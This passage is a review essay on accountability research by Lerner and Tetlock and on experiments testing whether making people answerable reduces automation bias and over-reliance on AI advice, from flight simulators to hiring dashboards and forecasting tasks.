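# Lerner and Tetlock on accountability and judgment, and what it means for human oversight of AI

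## Experiments on having to justify a judgment, 1983 to 1999

Since the late 1970s, psychologists have run experiments on how expecting to justify a judgment affects it. The best-known survey of that work is *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, which Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock published in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1999. They concluded that expecting to justify a judgment makes people take more care over it only under fairly specific conditions. Otherwise, it may change nothing or make the judgment worse.

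Their conclusion matters for artificial intelligence because so much now depends on people who check what AI systems produce. A loan officer or a doctor, for example, receives a system's recommendation and can approve or override it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this human oversight as the safeguard on which every legal regime for automated decisions relies, and says the hard part is specifying the qualities and abilities a person needs for their oversight to protect anyone. One popular answer is to make that person answerable. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that a teacher's sense of having to answer for a text-generating system's output can fade if nobody has settled who checks it, whereas a clear expectation of review can bring responsibility to mind before the teacher decides. The experiments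 that bear on this psychological claim are much older than the technology.

### What accountability means

In this research, accountability is a person's expectation that they may have to justify their judgments or actions to others, with consequences that depend on how those others receive the justification. *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, a paper on attitudes to civilian casualties in war, describes penalties ranging from scornful stares to the loss of livelihood, liberty or life, and rewards for those who justify themselves well. The audience is the person or body to whom someone expects to answer. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) reduce the idea to the question of who must answer to whom, for what, and under which ground rules. Changing any of these may also change the psychological effects.

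Accountability differs from both responsibility and incentives. A person can be to blame for a harm that nobody will ever ask about. *Don't blame me* (2026) treats genuine moral responsibility as the reason for putting a human in charge of an AI system, but that human may or may not expect questions afterwards. A bonus for correct answers rewards the result without requiring reasons. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) cite evidence that making a task more important worsened people's overconfidence, while having to justify their answers reduced it.

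Being watched is the condition most similar to having to justify a judgment. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* notes that some researchers count the mere presence of another person as a way of imposing accountability. But self-consciousness cannot explain the main findings below. Every accountable participant in the 1989 experiment expected to be tape-recorded, yet they thought in quite different ways depending on whom they expected to talk to and whether they had already taken a stand.

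### Three ways of coping

In 1985 Tetlock, then at Berkeley, set out a model of how people deal with an audience, in which the decision-maker is a kind of politician. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, an online summary of his chapter, he assumed that having to answer for one's conduct is a universal problem of social life, and that people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. He also assumed, as was common in psychology at the time, that people avoid mental effort where they can. From these assumptions, the model predicts three responses.

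When people know what the audience thinks and have not yet committed themselves, the easiest course is to conform, so they move their stated view towards the audience's. Some of these shifts are temporary. *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017) quotes Tetlock on "elastic-band shifts", in which people adopt the audience's view and return to their own once the audience has gone.

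People who have to justify a judgment but don't know what their audience thinks can't simply adopt the audience's view. They have to imagine what a reasonable critic might object to and look for the weak points in their own view first. Tetlock called this pre-emptive self-criticism, and most advocates of accountability hope for it.

People who have already taken a position are less inclined to adopt the audience's view or think harder about the issue, because changing course would now look weak. They put most of their mental effort into finding reasons why they were right all along, which is called defensive bolstering. These responses can mix, and people facing an unknown audience may both shift towards what they guess it thinks and think harder about the issue.

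### The experiment of 1989

Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger tested the model on 325 people, whom they assigned at random to eight groups. Each participant gave their views on affirmative action quotas, tuition fees at the University of California, a freeze on new American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and the death penalty.

The experimenter assured some participants that nobody could trace their answers, that researchers at a different institution would do the analysis, and that a five-digit number they chose would replace their name. The rest learned that they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Of these, some were told nothing about the other person's politics, some that the person was consistently liberal on issues like these, and some that the person was consistently conservative.

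The researchers also varied the order of the tasks. Some people wrote down their private thoughts on each issue before marking their position on seven-point scales, while others marked the scales first. The partner was to see only the scales, so the written thoughts are harder to dismiss as an attempt to impress the partner.

Two trained coders then scored the thoughts for integrative complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. The score reflects how many distinct sides of a question a person sees and whether the person connects them, regardless of which side the person favours. One participant, who wrote that capital punishment is barbaric and could not see why others found this hard to understand, scored 1. Another, torn between disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person, scored 3. Nobody scored 7, but one participant scored 5 for explaining why victims and criminals would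 see the matter differently and then naming the conditions under which the penalty was acceptable.

The table gives the average complexity of people's thoughts and the average liberalism of their stated positions, also on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, stand first | Liberalism, thoughts first | Liberalism, stand first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
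| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

Among people who wrote before taking a stand, those who expected a partner of unknown opinions averaged 2.05, against 1.56 for those who answered to nobody. A partner with known views had no such effect. Among people who wrote after taking a stand, those who expected the unknown partner scored lower than those who answered to nobody, 1.39 against 1.64. Taking a stand narrowed people's thinking only when they also expected to have to defend it, since those who answered to nobody scored about the same whether they wrote before or after.

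These are small changes at the bottom of a long scale. Under the coding rules, a score of 2 means that someone added an occasional qualifier or admitted some uncertainty, but did not set out two sides of an argument. The experiment showed that accountability changes how people think, but it could not show that accountability makes them right, because questions like the death penalty have no answer key to check against.

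People also conformed to their partner's views, but mainly if they wrote before marking the scales. In that group, people who knew that their partner was liberal reported more liberal positions than the anonymous group (5.49 against 4.80), and those with a conservative partner reported more conservative ones (4.37). People who marked the scales first barely moved towards either partner, although they too already knew their partner's views. This surprised Tetlock and colleagues, who had supposed that such shifts are quick and lazy, in which case the order of the tasks should hardly have mattered.

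Tetlock and colleagues proposed that the shift came from thinking. While writing, people tried to see the issue as their partner would, and they adopted some of that view. When the researchers controlled for how many liberal and conservative thoughts each person had listed, the shift shrank but did not vanish. This experiment is evidence against the hope that time to reflect will protect a decision-maker from pressure, because people who knew what the audience wanted conformed after reflecting and hardly at all when they had not reflected.

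Knowing an audience's views can also influence judgments outside politics. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 experiment with advertising agency staff, simulated a meeting about advertising copy. It found that accountability did not always lead managers to stress the most accurate information, and could encourage them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

### Learning of it too late

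All the accountable participants in the 1989 study knew from the start that a conversation was coming. The study varied whether they listed their thoughts before or after taking a stand. An earlier experiment, Tetlock's *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), instead varied when people learned that they were accountable.

Participants read the evidence in a criminal case and judged the defendant's guilt. The order of the evidence varied, to test for the primacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. Participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict did not show the effect. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that they also remembered the evidence better. Participants who found out only after reading showed the effect as strongly as those who never had to justify their verdict.

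This is probably because the early evidence affects how a reader interprets the rest. Someone who expects to be questioned reads the later items more carefully, which psychologists call pre-decisional accountability. Under post-decisional accountability, the reader learns about the questions only afterwards and has to work from a lopsided impression. An organisation creates this second kind when it picks cases for audit after its staff have decided them, without having told them beforehand that audits happen.

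### What the 1999 review concluded

Lerner and Tetlock reviewed these results and many others, and concluded that self-critical, effortful thought is most likely when people learn, before forming any opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also care about accuracy, be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be more interested in how the person reached the judgment than in any specific outcome. Researchers call this last distinction process versus outcome accountability.

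Most of these conditions make it harder to avoid careful thought. People can't simply conform to views they don't know, and a weak argument is less likely to satisfy a well-informed audience. Legitimacy matters because people resist when they think someone has no business questioning them. Lerner and Tetlock warned, in a passage that Beck quotes, that they may then assert their own views more vigorously or disengage from the task. Few workplaces meet all these conditions by accident, and Tetlock concluded in the same interview that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

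Even when the conditions hold, they lead people to make more effort, which corrects only some faults. According to the review, whether accountability helps depends on the source of the bias, and it tends to help when people are inattentive to their own reasoning and overlook relevant evidence. In laboratory experiments during the 1980s, Tetlock and his co-workers reduced three biases of this kind, namely the primacy effect, overconfidence, and the habit of explaining what others do by their character while ignoring their circumstances. Favourable results have also been found outside student samples. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* mentions professional accountants who relied less on rules of thumb in financial judgments when they were accountable.

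Other errors come from not knowing a rule, and accountability makes no difference to these. A person who has never learned how to combine a medical test result with the rarity of the disease will not work it out by worrying about an interview. Accountability does harm when the extra thought brings in information that should be left out, or when the option that looks easiest to defend is the biased one. Tetlock and Mellers list further examples from the literature, in which accountable people put more money into failing investments, fell for plausible but specious reasoning, and avoided risk and ambiguity fairly indiscriminately.

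Later work suggests that accountability may help only modestly, even in the favourable cases. In *justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, people had to justify how they had reached some of their judgments, and became less confident in those judgments but no more accurate. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found no benefit from process or outcome accountability in judgments of moral character, and cites pooled analyses in which the effects vary widely with the task and the audience. In *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, Lerner and Tetlock (2003) again held that the result depends on several factors at once. Their conditions are best read as a guide to when people will think harder, which may or may not lead to a better answer, depending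 on the problem.

### How extra thought can do harm: the dilution effect

The clearest evidence that accountability can do harm comes from an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, which met the main conditions for good accountability but still produced worse predictions. They studied the dilution effect, in which irrelevant details weaken a judgment based on good evidence. For example, people who are told only that a student studies 31 hours a week predict high grades. If they are also told how many plants he keeps, they become less sure, although the plants have nothing to do with his grades.

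Tetlock and Boettger gave 160 undergraduates a description of a student called Robert and asked them to predict his grade point average. They told participants to answer 3.0 if the information seemed useless. Some participants learned only that Robert studied either 31 or 3 hours a week. Others also read that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, described himself as cheerful, and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least four fifths of raters had judged each of these extra details worthless for predicting grades. Before participants saw any information about Robert, the researchers told the accountable group that they would be interviewed on tape about how they had formed their impressions, and promised the others confidentiality.

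When participants saw only Robert's study hours, the two groups judged him similarly. Unaccountable participants placed him 0.575 points from the average and accountable participants 0.62, above or below it depending on his hours. Adding irrelevant details reduced the distance to 0.315 for unaccountable participants and 0.11 for accountable ones, so the accountable participants treated a student who studied 31 hours a week and one who studied 3 as nearly alike.

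In a second scenario, participants rated how likely it was that a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser, on an 11-point scale, and the pattern was the same. Irrelevant facts, such as a skiing injury and a fondness for jokes, reduced the average distance from the midpoint from 2.35 to 1.45 among unaccountable participants, and from 2.55 to 0.45 among accountable ones.

Accountable participants used all the evidence they had, good and bad, rather than simply retreating to the middle of the scale, where there is less to defend. Tetlock and Boettger tested this by giving some participants additional evidence that was relevant and pointed the same way as the first. With that evidence, accountable participants made more extreme judgments than unaccountable ones. Their predictions were 0.78 points from the average grade, against 0.67, and their judgments in the abuse scenario were 3.65 points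 from the midpoint, against 2.65.

In their written thoughts, participants found meaning in the irrelevant details. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, and so of poor grades. Another read his cheerfulness as superficiality. A third decided that someone who plays sports must have energy, which ought to help. On the same complexity scale as before, accountable participants who read the irrelevant details scored 2.10, against 1.50 for the others. Complex thinking, which looks like a virtue in the political experiment, thus accompanied the mistake here, but it explains only part of the effect. When the researchers controlled for complexity, the extra dilution among accountable people weakened but did not disappear in the grades scenario, and in the other scenario it fell just short of statistical significance.

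Tetlock and Boettger doubted that dilution is always an error. In ordinary conversation people mention things because they are relevant, so participants given a list of facts by a researcher have some reason to assume that all of them matter. The experimenters had said that the information might not be useful, but the habit of assuming relevance is strong, and being interviewed about how they used the evidence probably strengthens it in participants. Tetlock and Boettger expected dilution to disappear if the extra facts were absurd enough, such as facts about methane storms on Jupiter. This defense is weaker for laboratory games with marbles in a bag, where the odds are fixed and dilution is clearly a mistake. Tetlock and Boettger's experiment did not test whether accountability makes people worse at those games too.

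## Accountability tested on users of automated aids, from 1996

In the 1990s Linda Skitka, who had worked with Tetlock on the 1989 audience experiment, began to study whether people would use automated aids more carefully if they had to answer for their decisions. The early experiments on accountability had not involved machines. Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, were investigating automation bias, or relying on an automated system's output instead of checking other available information.

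Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid did not report it. They make a commission error when they follow the aid's wrong advice even though other evidence contradicts it, often because they never looked at that evidence.

### Errors with and without an aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty undergraduates worked at a simulated flight display. Their most demanding task was using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target. Meanwhile, they watched a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. If they did nothing, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, with 100 such events in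 all.

Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, and students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They did not think the aid was infallible, since they guessed on average that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

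Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. They got about 11 more right than the other students on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. That is a net gain if every event matters equally, as it did in this simulation, but in a real cockpit one of those 6 errors could matter more than all 11 of the extra correct responses.

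Skitka also wanted to know whether people who make commission errors read the gauges and disregard them, or never look at them. She gave other participants written scenarios about an aeroplane, a car and a nuclear power plant, in which a computer and the gauges disagreed. She told them how reliable each source was, for example 80% for the computer and 90% for the gauges. With both sources in front of them, participants showed no general preference for the computer. They tended to follow the more reliable source, although in the car and power plant scenarios they also leaned towards whichever source recommended taking action. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had mostly failed to look at the gauges. According to the 1999 review, accountability can correct faults like inattention.

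A questionnaire after the flights gave another reason to try accountability. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. The correlations don't establish whether this attitude came before the errors, since students who had relied on the aid might describe it that way afterwards.

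Skitka tested simpler remedies in a further experiment with 144 students. She had some work alone and others in pairs, added the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions for some students, and told some during training that they must check all the aid's output. None of this significantly reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about omission and commission errors did reduce commission errors, to 2.59 out of 6, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it made no difference to omission errors.

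### Making students answer for their flying

The same group of researchers had been working on accountability since at least 1994, when Heers, Marchioro and colleagues presented a one-page conference paper, *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task*. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported results in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, using two different populations and a simulated cockpit. They found that people who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to automation bias.

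The best-known test is *Accountability and automation bias*, which Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000. They made some participants in a flight simulation accountable and compared them with others who were not. Cummings (2006) writes in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the accountable participants had to justify both strategies and outcomes. She reports that they made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. On this evidence, accountability did more than Skitka's training, which had helped with only one of the two types of error.

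The benefit of accountability probably depended on what participants had to answer for. It appeared when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both gave them a reason to check the gauges, because a missed event or a wrong button would count against them. Having to justify their speed would discourage this, because following the aid is quicker than checking it.

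### The airline pilots

In a study published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues also tested accountability on professional pilots of "glass cockpit" airliners, in which computer screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. This time, making people accountable had no significant effect on their performance.

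The researchers then compared pilots by whether they reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation, whatever the experimenters had told them. Pilots who felt accountable were significantly more likely to check the automation against other information, and less likely to make errors.

This second result cannot show that feeling accountable reduces pilots' errors, because the experimenters randomly assigned who would be told to answer for their flying, not who would feel answerable. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Or checking carefully may have made pilots readier to call themselves accountable. The researchers also made this comparison after the main one had failed, so the result is more likely to be a fluke than if they had planned it in advance. It still justifies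 another experiment, in which researchers find a way to change how accountable pilots feel and then count their errors.

Accountability helped students but not pilots, and the explanation that best fits the second result is that pilots already feel accountable. They answer to their airline and to regulators, and their own lives depend on the flight. Having to justify their decisions to an experimenter may add very little, whereas a student earning course credit starts with almost nothing at stake. If this is right, accountability should help most where people currently have little reason to care, and least in professions that already have licences and inquiries.

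A less convincing explanation is that the pilots were skilled enough to make few errors, which left accountability little to improve. Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias*, describe the link between experience and automation bias as unsettled, and cite evidence that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

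The difference might also be partly due to small samples. Professional pilots are much harder to recruit than undergraduates, and a small experiment can easily miss a moderate effect, so a nonsignificant result does not establish that accountability had no effect on the pilots. The accountability demands may also have differed, since a pilot who has to explain a whole flight can prepare in many ways that don't involve checking the automation. Comparing the two studies can't separate these explanations, because the studies differed in participants, task and simulator.

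The study also found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. An interviewer who believed such an account would conclude that the pilot had checked the automation's advice against evidence. Comparing the account with a recording of the flight would expose the mistake.

### Later experiments

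Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, studied the same question in combat identification, where a mistake can mean firing on one's own side. Fifty-two undergraduates searched a display with the help of an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more identification errors, but only when they were not held accountable. This supports the 2000 finding with a different task. It also suggests that accountability is most useful when the aid is poor, which makes sense because checking a good aid rarely reveals an error.

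People in these experiments supervised a machine, while those Wilkins (2019) studied in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, worked alongside one. He pointed out that earlier researchers had been present as authority figures, so their participants might have been responding to that authority as well as to the prospect of explaining themselves. In his experiment he posed as an assistant who knew little about the study.

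Forty students each ran a simulated hospital for 16 minutes, while a computer agent ran another. Each side scored a point for every patient it treated, and could lend doctors, nurses and surgeons to the other. The agent lent about as generously as the student did. Half of the students read on a training slide that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. Wilkins told the other half that he couldn't collect data because a hard drive was broken, and left an unplugged drive on the desk to make this believable.

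| Average result | Accountable | Not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.25 |
| Student's score | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Agent's score | 57.95 | 53.2 |
| Combined score | 137.55 | 135.8 |

Accountable students lent the agent more staff, so the agent treated more patients and the students treated fewer. The combined score hardly changed, and the small difference could easily have been due to chance. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021), the published version of the experiment, also reports that accountable students took longer to decide.

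Wilkins reads the extra lending as greater engagement with the whole system. It could equally mean that students were preparing for the interview, since generosity is easier to defend to a stranger than hoarding surgeons. The experiment can't distinguish between these readings. Students in the comparison group believed that nobody was recording anything, so some of the difference between the groups may come from being recorded rather than from having to justify oneself.

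The experiment also did not confirm that the accountable students felt accountable. Wilkins asked everyone how prepared they were to justify their decisions. The accountable group's ratings were slightly lower, at 5.55 against 5.95 on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant. The question may have measured confidence instead, since people can know an interview is coming and still feel unprepared for it.

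These experiments varied whether people had to answer at all and, to a lesser extent, what they had to answer for. They did not vary most of the conditions in the 1999 review. None compared people who learned they were accountable before deciding with people who learned afterwards. The demand to justify strategies and outcomes, as Cummings describes it, combined process and outcome accountability. Wilkins asked only about strategies, but his task was too different for a comparison. Tetlock added in an interview in Government Executive (2017) that people need to respect the audience, and these studies did not vary that either.

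The most important gap is that the audience in a real workplace may want something different from what the researcher wants. In a flight simulation, the researcher obviously wants correct responses, so a participant who tries to please the researcher will check the gauges. But a manager who has just paid for an automated system may want staff to follow it. The 1989 experiment suggests that staff who know this will lean towards the system's advice, so accountability could increase commission errors. How long the effect lasts is also unknown, as Wilkins noted, because experiments like his are short and real monitoring jobs go on for years.

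### How an interface can weaken accountability

Cummings argued that if accountability reduces automation bias, designers should worry about interfaces that weaken accountability, especially in systems that can harm people, such as weapons and medical devices. An interface can act as what she called a "moral buffer", which lets users distance themselves from their actions. They see symbols on a screen instead of people, and they may come to feel that the computer is in charge and responsible for any errors.

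Part of her evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 70% refused when they could see the other person, but only 35% refused when that person was out of sight and out of contact. This shows that distance from a victim matters, but Milgram's participants were obeying a human being, and the experiments did not test whether a computer's recommendation carries similar authority. Skitka's students are closer to the case Cummings had in mind, because they were using an automated aid and made more errors the more they felt that it had taken over their responsibility.

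One of her suggestions was to involve as few people as possible in each decision, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task. Skitka's experiment with pairs does not support this suggestion, since two people made about as many errors as one, but it does not refute it either, because participants did not have to justify their decisions.

Other features of an interface matter even when its users feel accountable. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Cummings describes a more extreme case from the Iraq war, when the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Accountability can motivate someone to check a recommendation,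 but the Patriot's operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, and their displays were confusing and often wrong.

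## Experiments with AI advice, 2021 to 2026

Making people answer for how they use an AI system may lead them to override it more often, but that only helps if the recommendations they override are wrong. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with imaginary intelligence analysts who judge which countries are secretly building nuclear weapons. The analysts are equally good at reading the evidence, but they differ in how much of it they need before raising the alarm. Those who need little evidence miss few weapons programmes but accuse many innocent countries, and those who need a lot do the reverse. Tetlock and Mellers conclude that accountability can only change the mix of errors people make, unless it changes what information they use or how they process it.

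The same applies to people who review AI recommendations. Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. Overriding a recommendation corrects it if it was wrong and introduces a mistake if it was right. The table shows a hypothetical reviewer before anyone makes her accountable, and two ways accountability might change her.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Correct decisions |
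|---|---|---|---|
| Before accountability | 3 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 91 |
| Readier to override | 6 of 10 | 10 of 90 | 86 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 6 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 94 |

If she only becomes more willing to override the AI, she catches twice as many errors as before but makes more mistakes overall. She also does worse than someone who accepts all the advice and gets 90 right. A study that counted only the errors she caught would not show that she did worse overall.

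In signal detection theory, which Tetlock and Mellers draw on, d′ (pronounced "d-prime") measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart. Here it is the share of wrong recommendations overridden minus the share of right recommendations overridden, with both shares first converted to scores on a standard normal curve. The reviewer's d′ is about 1.5 before accountability and stays there when she becomes more willing to override. It rises to about 2.3 only when she gets better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

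In the example, people who are readier to override reject three more wrong recommendations, but also eight more right ones. Being readier to override is still worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Some remedies reduce one error only by increasing the other. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found that always showing people a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Letting people decide when to ask another person for a second opinion sometimes reduced over-reliance without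 increasing under-reliance.

### Telling people that they are responsible

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested whether recruiters would check an AI system more carefully if they knew they were responsible for the decision. Their 93 participants, about 90% of them full-time students, played personnel managers. They had up to ten minutes to pick five of ten applicants for head of marketing, and then did the same for a job managing a psychosocial facility.

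A dashboard rated how well each applicant suited the job. In each task, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated another because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. Some also read a warning that similar systems had made errors and an instruction to check all the relevant information before deciding. Others read that European data protection law gives applicants a right not to have a machine alone decide about them, and that participants therefore had to verify the dashboard's assessment and were responsible for the decision. This group also expected to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

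The warning about errors led to some extra checking. In the first task, people who had read it opened 15.2 of the most detailed pages on average, compared with 8.3 for people who had read only the basic description. In the second, they spent 32 seconds reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, compared with 15 seconds for the basic-description group. The responsibility notice had no significant effect on either measure (10.5 pages and 18 seconds).

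Neither message improved people's choices. In both tasks, every group picked an average of between 4.1 and 4.5 suitable applicants out of five. Everyone had to choose exactly five people, so a participant who distrusted the dashboard indiscriminately would have replaced suitable applicants with unsuitable ones. This measure therefore distinguishes better judgment from readiness to override.

The result is surprising, since the responsibility notice met several of the conditions in the 1999 review. People read it before they saw any applicants, it told them they would be asked about their reasoning, and it gave no hint of which applicants the questioner preferred. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people improve when they are responsible for the process but not when they are responsible for the outcome. The notice mentioned both, so this doesn't explain much. They also suggest that everyone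 in an experiment expects to be evaluated, so the comparison group may have felt answerable too.

A simpler explanation is that the task was too easy. People who already choose more than four of the five best applicants have little room to improve. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest effect. The accountable students in the 2000 flight simulation had a much harder task.

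The error warning may have prompted more checking because people learned something about the dashboard from it, while the responsibility notice only gave them a motive to check. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes the challenge of estimating how likely an AI is to be right from that of deciding whether to follow its advice in a particular case. Someone who greatly overestimates a system may see no need to check it, however responsible they feel.

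People who had read the warning chose no better than the comparison group, but they rated their own performance higher, at 4.26 against 3.72 on a five-point scale. An organisation that evaluated its safeguards by asking reviewers to rate themselves would have concluded that the warning worked.

### Public officials and stereotypes

Public officials may accept an algorithm's advice selectively, when it matches their existing beliefs and stereotypes, which can lead to discrimination against disadvantaged groups. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat had found this habit in a survey experiment in the Netherlands. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, they set out to test whether pre-decisional accountability reduces it.

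When they repeated that earlier experiment with civil servants, however, the pattern did not appear. They had run the repeat shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly using a discriminatory algorithm. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and of bias in algorithms.

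The scandal may also have made officials expect more questions about their own decisions. But civil servants differ from the earlier participants in other ways, so the comparison can't show whether accountability caused the difference in results. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat's later experiment could show this, because they randomly assigned people to be accountable or not. Their abstract gives no result, and searches found no published version.

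### When following the AI is easier to defend

Accountability can also make people rely more on an algorithm if they think its advice will be easier to defend than their own judgment. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, found signs of this in an online experiment with 410 people in the United States.

Participants imagined owning a house, estimated its value, received advice, and then gave a final estimate. Some were deciding whether to sell the house. Others had to report its value on a small business loan application that a lender would review. The adviser was either an online valuation algorithm or an experienced estate agent, and always gave a value 6% below the participant's first estimate.

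The researchers measured the weight people gave to the advice, which is the change in their estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the advice. For example, someone who starts at $300,000, receives advice of $282,000 and settles on $291,000 has moved halfway to the advice, a weight of 0.5.

People who knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy gave its advice a weight of 0.53 when deciding whether to sell and 0.72 when applying for a loan. The fact that a lower valuation seems safer on a loan application doesn't fully explain the difference, because it should also have moved loan applicants further towards the estate agent's figure. They gave that figure a weight of 0.58, about the same as when deciding whether to sell.

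Aghazadeh and colleagues had not specifically predicted the increase. They think people prefer algorithms when they want to appear objective, and a further experiment supports this. People whose goal was to be objective favoured the algorithm over the human more strongly than people whose goal was to be accurate.

Some participants learned that 90% of the adviser's valuations were within $5,000 of the sale price. Among people applying for a loan, this raised the weight on the estate agent's advice from 0.58 to 0.79, but left the weight on the algorithm's advice almost unchanged at 0.70. The researchers' explanation is that accountable people examine an adviser more critically, and that people forgive errors less readily in algorithms than in humans.

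The experiment can't show whether relying more on the algorithm was a mistake. The algorithm's advice was always 6% below the participant's first estimate, however accurate that estimate was, so the experiment didn't test whether people could tell good advice from bad. The difference in accountability was also small. People applying for a loan rated their concern about justifying their use of the advice at 3.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.44 for people deciding whether to sell.

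### Sharing the blame

People may also follow advice because the adviser can take the blame if things go wrong. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch studied this with 143 managers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The managers imagined running a business that made walking aids. They forecast its sales for the coming year with help from either a marketing expert or an AI system.

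Both advisers gave the same forecast, which the researchers had deliberately made bad by using a method unsuited to growing sales. If a manager's final forecast was more than 10% off, the management board would question the manager's competence and demand a written justification. However, some managers could avoid the demand for a justification by leaving the advice unchanged, even if it was badly wrong.

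| Adviser and rule | Average change to the advice | Average error of the final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human, no escape | 5.05% | 16.98% |
| Human, escape possible | 2.76% | 18.40% |
| AI, no escape | 5.18% | 16.96% |
| AI, escape possible | 5.99% | 16.97% |

When the adviser was human, managers who could avoid giving a justification changed the advice about half as much as those who could not, and their forecasts were slightly worse. When the adviser was an AI, this option made little difference on average. But managers who felt comfortable interacting with AI systems changed the AI's advice less than those who did not (4.48% versus 6.85%) and made larger errors.

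This evidence is weak. Only 23 managers had both a human adviser and a way to escape, and the increase in their errors was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The rewards were also small, since even a perfect forecast earned less than one euro on top of the participation fee. Some managers may simply have preferred not to write a justification.

Aschauer and colleagues had expected managers to doubt that their superiors would let them blame an algorithm. Such doubts seem reasonable in the public sector. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (2025) found that citizens hold public organisations no less responsible when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does. But they hold an organisation more responsible if the algorithm was developed in-house than if it was developed externally.

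If an organisation makes staff explain only the decisions in which they depart from the AI, they can similarly avoid explaining themselves by following it. Aschauer and colleagues cite earlier research in which forecasters who had to explain their adjustments in writing made fewer and smaller ones. This would improve decisions if they dropped mainly bad adjustments, but they might equally drop good ones to avoid the writing.

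### The effort of correcting an AI

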